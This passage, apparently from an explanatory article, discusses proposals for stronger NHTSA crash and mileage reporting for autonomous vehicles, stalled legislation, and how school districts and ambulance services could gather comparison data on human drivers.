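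Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage and to say in crash reports whether a remote operator was driving. Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), and the industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation has stalled in Congress.

Developers cannot supply the data on human drivers that this comparison needs. School districts with cameras could count the vehicles that stop for a bus as well as those that pass it, and ambulance services could record each time any vehicle holds them up and for how long.
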